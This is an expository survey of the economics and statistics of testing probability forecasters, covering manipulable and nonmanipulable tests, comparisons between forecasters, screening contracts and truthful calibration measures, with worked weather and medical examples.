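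The same theorem rules out a common way economists describe uncertainty. Following Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, a tester might consider every process within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a baseline process. This divergence is the expected total advantage in log score, over all days, from forecasting with the true process instead of the baseline. If the divergence is limited to α, no average forecast is further than √(1 − e^(−α)) from the baseline, so the class is not testable. For example, if the baseline chance of rain is 50% and α is 1, the true chance could be 60% on at most about 50 days, and the distance never exceeds 0.80.

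### Why likelihood ratios are the best test

Pomatto proves that no other comparison would need fewer days than a likelihood-ratio test. Once the tester has set the number of days for each possible announcement and the required pass rate for informed forecasters, such as 95%, some likelihood-ratio test gives uninformed forecasters the lowest guaranteed chance of passing among all tests that meet these conditions. This holds for every class, testable or not.

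The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics. Suppose a tester must accept process *P* at least 95% of the time when it is true, and wants to accept it as rarely as possible when the truth is another process, *Q*. Each history the tester accepts adds its probability under *P* to the chance of accepting *P* correctly, and its probability under *Q* to the chance of accepting *P* wrongly. The tester should therefore start with the histories whose probability under *P* is highest relative to their probability under *Q*, and continue until their total probability under *P* reaches 95%.

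Here the forecaster chooses *P* by announcing it, perhaps strategically, and the tester chooses *Q* by choosing a prior, whereas in a textbook problem both are given. Pomatto's tester picks the prior that makes the forecaster's best announcement as weak as possible, then applies the lemma to each announcement separately, so the required ratio can differ between announcements.

The 10,000-day test above fails an informed forecaster only 0.3% of the time, so a tester who can accept a 5% failure rate can make it stricter. The tester could require the history to be 12.5 times as probable under the 70% rate as under the benchmark. The passing range then narrows to 6,910–7,090 wet days, and the chance of passing under the benchmark falls from 2.7% to 1.8%.

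### Weather with a memory

Few real processes have a fixed rate and independent days. In a Markov process, tomorrow's chance of rain depends on today's weather but not on anything earlier. Two numbers describe how the weather changes: the chance of rain after a wet day and the chance after a dry day. The imaginary rival can treat each as uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%. If the forecaster announces 80% after wet days and 30% after dry ones, then under that forecast the long-run frequency of rain after wet days is exactly 80% with probability one. The rival gives this event probability zero, so the distance is 1. Pomatto uses this argument to show that the whole class of Markov processes is testable.

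Mixing processes are more general. Today's weather may affect tomorrow's and next month's, but its influence on events in the far future fades to nothing. Pomatto proves that a class of mixing processes is testable if, for every number *n*, it has *n* members that disagree completely about events arbitrarily far ahead. Mixing alone isn't enough, since the members of a class might disagree only about the first day.

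Suppose that ten of the members have independent days, with fixed rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. All possible weather can be divided into ten events according to which rate is closest to the long-run frequency. The average of the ten members gives each event a probability of 10%. But any mixing process the forecaster announces must give each event a probability of 0 or 1, because the event depends only on the far future. It therefore gives one of the ten events a probability of 1, so its distance from the average is at least 0.9. With *n* members, the distance is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

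### When the rate is itself random

A process is exchangeable if the probability of a history depends only on the number of wet days, not their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable process is equivalent to drawing a rate from some distribution and then making each day independently wet with that probability. The class of exchangeable processes is closely related to the class of fixed rates, but it is convex and compact, so no finite test works.

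The difference is that this class contains the imaginary rival. An uninformed forecaster can announce the rival's own forecasts, which Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives as

(wet days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2)

After 7 wet days out of 10, for example, the forecast is 8/12, or 67%. Someone who knows that a machine drew the rate of wet days uniformly between 0 and 1 would give the same forecast. A test that accepts the true probabilities at least 1 − ε of the time must therefore accept these forecasts at least that often, averaged over the possible rates.

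With unlimited data, however, the tester can succeed. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, construct a sequential test for this class that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. The tester can learn the rate that nature drew from the long-run frequency of rain, and the distribution the forecaster claims it came from by looking at the forecasts. The first forecast is the average of that distribution. If the forecaster says 50% first and 67% after one wet day, the claimed chance of two wet days is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is the average of the squared rate. If the forecaster says 50% both times, that average is 1/4, which is possible only if the rate is certain to be 50%. Later forecasts give the averages of higher powers, and all these averages together determine the distribution.

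The tester now has a claimed distribution and a single draw from the true one. Sandroni and Shmaya apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's nonmanipulable test to this pair. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, while an uninformed forecaster is certain to fail for some exchangeable processes. These guarantees require the tester to know the exact rate. An estimate from a finite record is not enough, however accurate it is.

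### Learning by a chosen date

De Finetti's theorem splits a process into a random draw and a simpler process. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) study when other processes have a similar split. They look for components that an observer can learn from the data and that are sufficient for prediction, meaning that further observation doesn't improve a component's predictions. They show that such a split exists and is unique under a mixing condition on the far future.

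*Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses this class to design a test. The forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester checks that prediction. An informed forecaster passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test. According to the abstract of an earlier talk on this work at the Technion (2007), the class includes exchangeable and Markov processes and "encompasses all processes used in Bayesian statistics".

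The tester can handle this larger class but not exchangeable processes alone, because an uninformed forecaster can succeed under every exchangeable process. A forecaster who knows only that the rate is fixed can watch for 10,000 days and then usually predict the later frequency to within one percentage point. The larger class also contains every fixed sequence of wet and dry days, including one that looks like coin tosses for 20,000 days and then stays dry forever. An informed forecaster knows when that change will come, but an uninformed one doesn't know how long to wait, because for any date they choose, some process in the class changes later.

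A subset of a testable class is therefore not always testable. With a narrower class, the tester knows more about the outcomes, but the class also loses processes on which the uninformed forecaster would have failed the test.

### The price of a wrong assumption

The tests above protect an informed forecaster only if the true process is in the class. Suppose it rains on 90% of winter days and 50% of summer days, with the two seasons equally long. Before seeing any weather, a tester who assumes a fixed rate will reject an expert who announces this pattern. Over a run of whole years, someone who announces 70% for every day will almost certainly pass, although their forecasts are worse than the expert's in both seasons.

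A larger class reduces this risk. Pomatto describes classes that cannot be enlarged without becoming untestable. Each contains every process at a distance of more than 1 − ε from a fixed benchmark process, and the tester can hold both kinds of error to ε by comparing forecasters with the benchmark.

Olszewski and Sandroni give a similar example with a fair coin as the benchmark. They exclude only processes whose forecasts stay too close to 50%, measured by the average squared gap. With this restriction, the earlier test that requires a ratio of at least 20 becomes fair to informed forecasters. If the correct forecasts are always 20% or 80%, for example, an informed forecaster passes it more than 99% of the time after 100 days. Stewart objects that a forecast near 50% can be very informative. If everyone else expects a 90% chance of rain, an expert who correctly says 50% knows something valuable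 but fails this test.

Large classes also weaken the tester's guarantee. In a 2019 version of the paper, Pomatto points out that such a test deters uninformed forecasters only if they judge the test by the worst process in the class, which requires them to be more pessimistic as the class grows.

### A tester with a prior

Stewart avoids the worst case by giving the tester a prior over outcome processes and judging both errors by that prior. He argues that the usual requirement, never to fail an informed forecaster under any process, makes sense only for a tester with an extreme aversion to uncertainty. In his test, the tester updates the prior each day and makes a forecast of their own. The forecaster passes if two conditions hold:

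1. In the long run, the ratio of the probability that the forecaster gave the observed weather to the probability that the tester gave it stays above 1.
2. The squared differences between the two sets of forecasts add up to infinity.

Without the second condition, a forecaster could take some risks until the ratio rose above 1, and then copy the tester's forecasts forever to keep it there. With the condition, an uninformed forecaster passes with probability zero under the tester's prior, even if they know that prior. The forecaster therefore fails under almost every process the tester considers possible, which is a stronger result than failing under one process in a class. The tester needs only the daily forecasts, but must wait forever for a final verdict.

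An informed forecaster fails only if the tester learns the true probabilities too quickly. Suppose the prior is uniform over fixed rates and the true rate is 70%. The tester's forecasts approach 70%, but their squared error on day *t* shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*. The expected sum of these squared errors is about 1.7 after 10,000 days and 2.6 after a million. It grows without limit, so the informed forecaster passes with probability one.

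If the prior instead gives a 50% chance to each of two very different processes, the tester will soon know which one is true, and the informed forecaster will fail. No test could do well with this prior, though, since an uninformed forecaster can guess the process and be right half the time. Stewart shows that, whatever the prior, the processes under which an informed forecaster might fail form a topologically small set. Feinberg and Lambert (2011) obtain a similar guarantee in *Mostly Calibrated* with a sequential test based on calibration. Failures in Stewart's test do a patient tester little harm, because an informed forecaster fails only when the tester's own forecasts have become almost as good.

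## Does it help to compare forecasters or to pay them?

Stewart's tester needs a prior to produce the forecasts that the forecaster must beat. A tester without a prior can instead use a proper scoring rule, such as the log score, to judge which of two forecasters is better. The rule can't show, however, whether a single forecaster is any good.

The lowest average log loss that anyone can expect is the entropy of the outcome process, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. For a day with chance of rain *q*, the entropy is

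−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

The entropy is 0.693 when the chance of rain, *q*, is 50%, 0.325 when it is 90%, and zero when the weather is certain. Suppose a forecaster says 70% every day and averages a log loss of 0.611. If every day has an independent 70% chance of rain, this equals the entropy and nobody could do better. If it rains on 90% of winter days and 50% of summer days, the same forecaster still averages about 0.611, but someone who knew about the seasons would average 0.509. Since the tester doesn't know the entropy, Foster and Vohra consider proper scoring rules good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

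When two forecasters are compared, the entropy adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out. The forecaster who knows about the seasons beats the one who always says 70% by about 0.102 per day, and the tester can measure this lead without knowing how predictable the weather is.

### Comparing likelihoods

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a test for finding which of two forecasters is informed. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the observed outcomes and chooses the forecaster with the higher product, who is also the one with the lower total log loss. If one of the two is informed, the test can identify that forecaster with any desired precision by a fixed date, and the tester needs no prior knowledge of the outcome process. An uninformed rival can avoid losing only by staying close to the true probabilities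 on all but a limited number of days.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein rely on a 1992 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, but a simpler calculation shows why such a limit exists. Let *R* be the uninformed forecaster's product divided by the informed one's. If the informed forecaster says *p* and the uninformed one says *q*, the day multiplies √*R* on average by

√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

This is 1 if the forecasts agree and at most √(1 − *d*²) if they differ by *d*. After 600 days on which they differ by at least 10 percentage points, the expected value of √*R* is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The uninformed forecaster is ahead only if √*R* is above 1, and the probability of that is then below 5%. This holds for every outcome process, however the uninformed forecaster chooses *q*.

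Sandroni's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a forecaster judged alone. Suppose a hidden coin toss each day sets the chance of rain at either 80% or 20%. To anyone who can't see the tosses, every day has a 50% chance of rain, so a tester judging one forecaster must accept a forecast of 50% every day. A rival who knows the tosses will say 80% or 20%. After 100 days, the chance that the 50% forecaster is ahead of this rival is less than 0.1%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that when a rival knows which outcome process a lottery picked, the tester can no longer treat the lottery as a single process.

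For the comparison to work, the uninformed forecaster must not know the rival's method. Foster and Vohra point out that the rival's method and the comparison rule together form a test, so a forecaster who knows both can manipulate it. For example, the forecaster could copy the rival's probabilities, rule out one random ten-day history as in Pomatto's example, and beat the rival 99.9% of the time. If the rival is informed, though, the winner's forecasts will be almost exactly right.

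The test can also choose the wrong forecaster when the two hardly differ. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, describe a case in which the informed forecaster gives rain a slightly lower chance than the rival on the first day, such as 99% against 100%, and both forecast 100% after that. If it rains on the first day, the rival's product stays about 1% higher forever and the test chooses the rival. Kavaler and Smorodinsky would name a winner only if the ratio of the products grows without limit, and otherwise call the comparison inconclusive. Their version has zero probability of choosing an uninformed forecaster over an informed one, but it needs an infinite record.

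### Cross-calibration

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test to two or more forecasters. With two, their cross-calibration test works as follows:

1. The tester divides the range from 0% to 100% into at least five equal intervals.
2. Each day, both forecasters name an interval at the same time.
3. The tester groups the days by the pair of intervals named.
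4. A forecaster passes if, in every group that keeps growing, the frequency of rain settles inside that forecaster's own interval or on its edge.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 75% on half the days and 35% on the others. Forecaster A knows which days are which, and forecaster B always names the interval from 50% to 60%.

| A's interval | B's interval | Days | Rainy days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
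| 70–80% | 50–60% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 30–40% | 50–60% | 200 | 70 | 35% |

B looks calibrated when judged alone, because it rained on 220 of the 400 days, or 55%. When the tester separates the days by A's forecasts, B's interval is wrong in both groups and A's is right in both, so A passes and B fails if these frequencies persist.

The frequency can't lie in two intervals that don't touch, so two forecasters can both pass only if they name the same interval or neighbouring ones on all but finitely many days. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the others do, so an uninformed rival can pass only if its forecasts eventually stay close to the truth. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any given strategy has zero probability of doing this, except under a topologically small set of outcome processes. They cannot say in advance how long it will take to expose the uninformed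 forecaster, whereas Al-Najjar and Weinstein's time limit is the same for every process.

Cross-calibration also fails to detect mistakes that a forecaster eventually stops making. In another of Kavaler and Smorodinsky's examples, one forecaster is certain that the first day will be dry and every later day wet, and the other is certain of rain every day. If the first forecaster is right, the dry first day proves the second forecaster wrong, and the likelihood ratio identifies the better one immediately. Both still pass cross-calibration, because a single day has no effect on long-run frequencies.

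### When nobody is informed

A comparison always has a best performer, even if none of the forecasters knows anything. If the chance of rain is 30% every day, a forecaster who always says 50% will beat one who always says 60%. Feinberg and Stewart note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test has no power against forecasters who all choose their forecasts strategically.

In a 2009 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni studied comparative tests, which compare several forecasters to select one who knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can still produce false forecasts that pass, without coordinating and however the outcomes turn out. According to Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, this holds even if the tester has unlimited data.

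Feinberg and Stewart offer a partial defence, a strict version of their test in which the intervals don't share edges. Whatever strategies the uninformed forecasters use, the probability that any two of them both pass is zero, except on a topologically small set of weather sequences. But some informed forecasters fail the strict test too. Suppose the chance of rain rises quickly towards 10% but never reaches it. An informed forecaster always names the interval below 10%, but fails because the frequency of rain converges to exactly 10%, which belongs only to the next interval.

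The strict test also requires the forecasters to make their random choices separately, since otherwise they could act as a single forecaster. Even then one of them can pass without being informed, because for any fixed strategies of the others, some strategy passes almost surely on every sequence. So the tester needs some other reason to believe that one of the forecasters is informed.

### Contracts that screen forecasters

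A tester could try to keep uninformed forecasters away, rather than detect them, by offering a contract that only informed ones would accept. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) prove in *Contracts and uncertainty* that no such contract exists if the true probabilities could be anything. Their result covers every payment schedule based on the forecast and the outcome, including the fee and penalty discussed earlier.

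In one of their examples, the forecaster states the chance *p* of a single event, such as rain tomorrow, and receives the following payment, where a negative payment is a loss:

| Forecast | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 50% | (1 − *p*)² − 1.4 | *p*² + 1.1 |
| *p* of 50% or more | (1 − *p*)² + 1.1 | *p*² − 1.4 |

A forecaster who knows the true chance of rain and reports it expects to gain at least 0.1, whatever that chance is. Every forecast loses at least 0.4 under one of the two outcomes, but a forecaster who doesn't know the chance can still expect to gain by tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100%. One of these forecasts earns 1.1 and the other loses 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.35 whether it rains or not.

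The general proof uses the same minimax argument as for tests, with the expected gain in place of the chance of passing. The result extends to contracts over many days if the payments are bounded and the forecaster discounts the future. It doesn't apply to the earlier contract based on a nonmanipulable test, because there the forecaster is assumed to care about distant penalties as much as immediate ones.

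Olszewski and Sandroni assume that uninformed forecasters are so averse to uncertainty that they judge a contract by its worst case. Even these forecasters accept every contract that all informed forecasters would accept.

*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) shows that screening is possible if the true probabilities come from a restricted class that meets certain conditions related to convexity. Suppose tomorrow's chance of rain is either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely, and the tester pays $17 minus $100 times the squared error. An informed forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.09 and gains $8 on average. An uninformed forecaster's best forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 and loses $8.

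If the chance could also be 50%, a forecaster who knew it was 50% would also expect to lose $8 and would refuse this contract. Babaioff and colleagues accept such refusals because they want to attract only experts whose knowledge is valuable for the tester's decisions. Here, an expert who confirms a 50% chance leaves the tester's estimate unchanged. According to *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), Babaioff and colleagues' model includes a common prior, and an uninformed forecaster judges the contract by its average payoff under that prior. Screening therefore doesn't depend on an extreme aversion to uncertainty.

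Payment can also depend on a comparison. Barreras and Riascos pay each forecaster for beating the rival's Brier score, plus a small bonus. The payment might be $2 plus $100 times the difference between the rival's squared error and the forecaster's own. An informed forecaster expects at least $2, whatever the rival says. An uninformed forecaster who thinks the chance of rain could be 30% or 70% can do no better than say 50%, and expects to lose $2 if the rival is informed.

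Barreras and Riascos suggest their contract could settle the debate about screening, but it works only if uninformed forecasters judge it by the worst case and believe their rival might be informed. If two uninformed forecasters agree to give the same number, each collects $2 whatever the weather.

### Experts who can learn

In all these contracts, an informed forecaster already knows the relevant probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang instead define an expert as someone who can find out more before making a forecast, and a charlatan as someone who can't. Both may start with the same beliefs. For example, two advisers might give a drug trial the same chance of success, but only one could design and interpret a pilot study.

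Whitmeyer and Zhang use a contract from Olszewski and Sandroni's work on falsifiability. The forecaster receives a payment, names an outcome as impossible, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose a drug's chance of success in a trial is either 75% or 25%, and a $1,000 pilot study would indicate the correct chance with probability 75%. The payment is $7,500 and the penalty is $16,000.

A charlatan who considers both chances equally likely has to guess which outcome won't occur. The guess is wrong half the time, so the expected penalty is $8,000. The charlatan would lose $500 on average and therefore refuses. An expert with the same beliefs can run the pilot study and name the outcome that its result makes less likely. This reduces the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8 and the expected penalty to $6,000. After paying for the study, the expert gains $500 on average.

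Every expert can expect at least this gain, because the 3/8 doesn't depend on the expert's initial beliefs. A larger penalty makes information more valuable without raising the cost of the study. The tester can therefore set the payment low enough to deter the charlatan, provided the tester knows an upper limit on the cost and how much the study can reduce the risk. If the cost could be arbitrarily high, no single contract would work, because at a high enough cost even an expert would choose not to learn.

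The contract doesn't deter every charlatan. One who gives the drug a 40% chance of success will say that success is impossible and expect to gain $1,100 after an expected penalty of $6,400. In this example, only charlatans who put the chance between about 47% and 53% refuse the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and also deter every charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes. A charlatan might already hold any belief that an expert might reach by learning, so if every charlatan expected a loss, experts would too.

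Whitmeyer and Zhang's charlatans have definite beliefs and care only about the average payoff. A charlatan who feared the worst case would also refuse, since the worst-case expected loss is at least $500 however he chooses the outcome. The experts must also care only about the average, because an expert who dreaded the $16,000 penalty might reject the contract even though it pays on average.

### Advice that nobody follows

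Comparison becomes harder when the tester sees only decisions. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a decision maker, such as a government, and an adviser, such as the opposition, who recommends what to do. One of them has all of the other's information and more. Everyone sees the result of the chosen action, but nobody learns what a rejected recommendation would have achieved.

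In one example, the decision maker repeatedly chooses between a safe project worth 2 and a risky one worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The risky project is better if its chance of success is above 50%. The table below shows two situations, each with three equally likely cases. In every case, each party honestly favours the project that looks better to it.

| Decision | Advice | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the decision maker knows more |
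|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, the decision maker either missed a good project or was right to avoid a bad one. The record looks the same in both situations, because the tester sees the risky project's results only in the bottom row, where it succeeds 80% of the time. So even an unlimited record of honest decisions can't show who knows more.

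Babichenko then assumes that both parties care only about winning the comparison. The tester gives each round a score based on the decision, the advice and the observed result, and chooses the winner by the average score. If one party acts after seeing the other's choice, as oppositions usually do, no such scoring test can always identify the better informed party. Such a test does exist in some special cases, for example when there is one safe and one risky project and the adviser speaks first.

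If the decision maker and the adviser choose at the same time, Babichenko does find a scoring test that works. With two possible actions, the decision maker's score is the value of the result when the decision matches the advice, and minus that value when it doesn't, so the adviser tries to avoid a match. Each must be unpredictable, and the decision maker can find the right balance between the actions only by knowing how valuable they are.

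This test gives the decision maker a reason to choose badly. If one action is worth 9 and the other 1, and both parties know this, the decision maker's best strategy is to choose the better action only 10% of the time, which yields an average of 1.8 instead of 9. With two actions, no scoring test that identifies the better informed party can guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, and choosing by coin toss already achieves half.

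To avoid both problems, Babichenko suggests also asking the decision maker and the adviser to forecast the result of the decision maker's action. The tester can check both forecasts, because everyone sees that result, and the better informed party will have the lower average squared error in the long run. A small additional reward for good results gives the decision maker a reason to choose well.

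## Can a forecaster who knows the truth gain by misreporting it?

Babichenko found that some scoring tests give even a well-informed decision maker a reason to choose badly. Calibration measures can similarly give an informed forecaster a reason to misreport. Honest forecasts are calibrated in the long run, but in any finite record chance leaves a gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. A forecaster who knows what is coming can close that gap by misreporting later forecasts.

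### Three blocks of days

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three blocks of equal length, here 100 days each. In the first block, a fair coin toss decides whether each day is wet or dry. Every day in the second block is dry, and every day in the third is wet. The forecaster knows all this, so the honest forecasts of rain are 50% in the first block, 0% in the second and 100% in the third.

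Only the coin tosses contribute to the honest forecaster's ECE. The number of wet days in 100 fair tosses differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the expected ECE is about 4/300, or 1.3 percentage points. For *T* days in total, it is about 0.23/√*T*.

Suppose it rains on 56 of the first 100 days. In the second block, the forecaster can falsely say 50% on 12 days that are certain to be dry:

| Forecast | Honest record | Record with 12 false reports |
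|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 wet days of 100 | 56 wet days of 112 |
| 0% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 88 |
| 100% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| ECE | 2 points | 0 |

If it had rained on only 47 of the first 100 days, the forecaster would have waited for the third block and said 50% on 6 of the wet days. The later blocks are long enough to balance any result of the tosses, so this forecaster always ends with an ECE of zero.

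On average, the forecaster misreports only about 8 of the 300 forecasts, but each time reports 50% for a day whose weather they know for certain. This worsens the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. With 12 false reports, it rises from 0.083 to 0.093.

A gain of 1.3 points hardly matters to a tester with a tolerance of 10 points. It matters more to someone who ranks forecasters by their calibration error, because the honest forecaster will rank below the one who lies.

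### Truthful, complete and sound

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, began the systematic study of this problem. They look for a measure with three properties:

- It is truthful if, under every outcome process, no strategy has a lower expected error than reporting the true probabilities.
- It is complete if the average error per round of calibrated forecasts shrinks to zero as the record grows.
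- It is sound if the average error of miscalibrated forecasts does not shrink to zero.

Any two of these properties are easy to achieve. A measure that is always zero is truthful and complete but not sound, because it gives miscalibrated forecasts zero too. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 however long the record is. ECE on a fixed grid is complete and sound, but the three blocks show that it isn't truthful.

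Haghtalab and colleagues found that the other common calibration measures aren't truthful either, even when the weather isn't contrived. If the outcomes are independent and no true probability is close to 0 or 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error is of order √*T*. A forecaster who shades later forecasts away from the true probabilities can keep it to a power of the logarithm of *T*, as with fair coin tosses.

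Their solution applies the smooth error to random parts of the record. The tester tosses a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, computes the smooth error over the days that count, and averages the result over all possible tosses. The forecaster can still balance the full record, but a random half of a balanced record is usually unbalanced. In the three-block example, the honest forecaster's total error averages about 2.8, a surplus or shortage of 2.8 wet days. The false reports reduce this to about 2.1, whereas they reduced the ECE to zero. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, under every outcome process, the honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

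A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcome process can keep the total error to order √*T* on every sequence, so this measure does not identify uninformed forecasters.

### Why no measure is exactly truthful

Gokul and colleagues prove that a complete and sound measure can't remove the incentive to misreport entirely, even when the outcomes are independent.

Suppose ten fair coin tosses decide the weather on the first ten days, and the next ten days are certain to be wet. The first ten days will all be dry with probability 1 in 1,024. If that happens, an honest forecaster's record contains ten forecasts of a 50% chance of rain, all followed by dry days, and ten forecasts of 100%, all followed by rain, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 50% during the ten wet days, the record has twenty forecasts of 50% and ten wet days, which looks perfectly calibrated.

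A forecaster who lies only after this rare history gains when it occurs and loses nothing otherwise. For ECE, the lie reduces the error from 0.25 to zero, so the expected gain is 0.25/1,024, or about 0.0002.

This argument assumes that the measure ignores the order of the days. A measure might instead treat ten dry days followed by ten wet ones as suspicious. The general proof covers such measures by changing a record one day at a time:

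1. Compare two ways of making a record from *T* fair coin tosses. In the calibrated record, the forecast is always 50%. In the miscalibrated record, it is 50% on every dry day and 100% on every wet day, so it never rains after a forecast of 50%.
2. If *T* is large enough, any complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated record a higher expected error.
3. Starting from day 1, switch the days from the calibrated method to the miscalibrated one. The expected error must rise at some switch, say on day *m*.
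4. This switch makes a difference only if day *m* is wet, when it replaces a forecast of 50% with 100%. So after at least one history of the earlier days, saying 100% on a wet day *m* gives a higher expected error than saying 50%.
5. Now choose weather that allows an honest forecaster to produce this history. Let it rain for certain on the days when the history contains a forecast of 100%, and on day *m*. Let fair tosses decide all the other days.

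An honest forecaster says 100% on day *m*. A forecaster who says 50% if the special history has occurred, and is honest otherwise, has a lower expected error.

The guaranteed gain is tiny because the special history may require a dry result on nearly every toss. With a fair coin, the gain is at least 4/(*T* × 2^*T*) times the difference in expected error from step 2. For 100 days, the multiplier is about 3 × 10⁻³². A coin that comes up wet less often makes the history more likely. The bound still shrinks exponentially as the record grows, but lowering the chance of a wet result can make the rate arbitrarily slow.

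Gokul and colleagues extend the result to the weaker definitions of completeness and soundness that Haghtalab and colleagues used, which consider only forecasters who repeat one number. If the true rate is 75%, an exactly truthful measure gives someone who always says 50% at most three times the honest forecaster's expected error. So if the honest forecaster's error shrinks to zero, the other forecaster's error does too, and the measure isn't sound. Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related impossibility results in 2026.

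### A nearly truthful measure

The same paper shows how to make the incentive almost disappear. The tester starts with a measure such as the smooth error per round and computes

(smooth error − threshold, or 0 if this is negative) + weight × Brier score

The threshold is a little larger than the error that luck usually causes, so an honest forecaster rarely exceeds it and has almost nothing to gain by balancing the record. But a strategic forecaster might reduce the first term to zero, which would make the honest forecaster's small expected error infinitely larger by comparison. The Brier score prevents this because no strategy has a lower expected Brier score than honest reporting.

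Suppose the threshold and the weight are both 0.1. In the three-block example with 56 wet days, the first term is zero for both forecasters. The honest forecaster scores 0.0083 and the one who made 12 false reports scores 0.0093, so the honest forecaster now ranks first.

The threshold and weight both shrink as the record grows, which keeps the measure complete and sound. Gokul and colleagues give explicit bounds for kernel calibration error, a relative of the smooth error. Under these bounds, after 10,000 days with a threshold and weight of 0.1, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most 0.004% above the lowest possible. But the first term misses any miscalibration below the threshold, as a test with a tolerance does.

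### Forecasts without feedback

In all the strategies above, the forecaster uses the outcomes of earlier days to choose which false reports to make. In a batch, the forecaster makes every forecast before seeing any outcome. For example, a doctor might assess a hundred scans before learning any of the diagnoses.

Even then, ECE isn't truthful. Suppose each of 100 scans is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of showing a tumour, and the doctor knows which. If the doctor forecasts honestly, chance variation in the two groups gives an expected ECE of about 4.5 points. Forecasting 50% for every scan lowers it to about 4.0, because an excess of tumours among some scans partly cancels a shortage among others when all the scans are in one group. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the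 ECE or the smooth error, whatever the outcomes.

For batches of independent cases, they construct a measure that is exactly truthful, complete and sound, which they call the averaged two-bin calibration error. The tester computes it as follows:

1. Choose a cut at random between 0% and 100%, and separate the forecasts below the cut from the rest.
2. In each of the two groups, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes, and square the total.
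3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible cuts.

To see why this is truthful, take any group of cases with forecasts *r* and true probabilities *p*. The expected square of the group's total is

(Σ (*r* − *p*))² + Σ *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part comes from luck. If the cases are independent, its total across the groups is the same however the forecasts divide the cases, so the forecaster can't reduce it. Honest forecasts make the first part zero in every group, which is the best possible result.

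The squared version of ECE lacks this property because it divides each group's square by the group's size. The error due to luck then grows with the number of groups, so a forecaster can lower the expected error by merging groups. In the example with 100 scans, the new measure correctly favors honest forecasts, with an expected error of 0.0016 compared with 0.0025 for saying 50% every time.

This measure would no longer be truthful with feedback, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether day one is wet, and day two is certain to be wet. Without feedback, the honest forecasts of 50% and 100% have an expected error of 0.0625, the lowest possible. With feedback, a forecaster who sees that day one was dry can falsely forecast 50% for day two. One of the two days given a 50% chance is then wet, so the error is zero. If day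 one is wet, the forecaster stays honest. This strategy halves the expected error to 0.03125.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a single coin toss makes both days wet or both dry. Honest forecasts of 50% for each day have an expected error of 0.25. Forecasting 40% for one day and 60% for the other reduces it to 0.226, because some cuts then separate the two days, and the tester squares their errors separately instead of adding them first.

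### When people act on a threshold

Many people use a threshold to act on forecasts, for instance carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) look for measures that limit how much any such person can lose by following the forecasts, compared with always taking the same action. They prove that when forecasts come with feedback, a complete measure with this guarantee can't be even roughly truthful.

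An example shows the conflict. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, rises after each wet day and falls after each dry one. The first change is 0.1 percentage points, and each later change is a tenth the size of the one before. If the first three days are wet, dry and wet, the honest forecasts for those days are 50%, 50.1% and 50.09%, and the forecast for the fourth day is 50.091%. Because the changes shrink quickly, every later forecast is higher than the forecasts for the two wet days and lower than the forecast for the dry day.

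If this continues, the forecast will be above some threshold near 50.09% on every dry day and below it on every wet day. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above that threshold will carry it on exactly the wrong days. A measure that accounts for this person's loss must give the honest forecaster a large error. But a forecaster who says 50% every day is almost exactly right, so completeness requires the measure to give that forecaster a small error.

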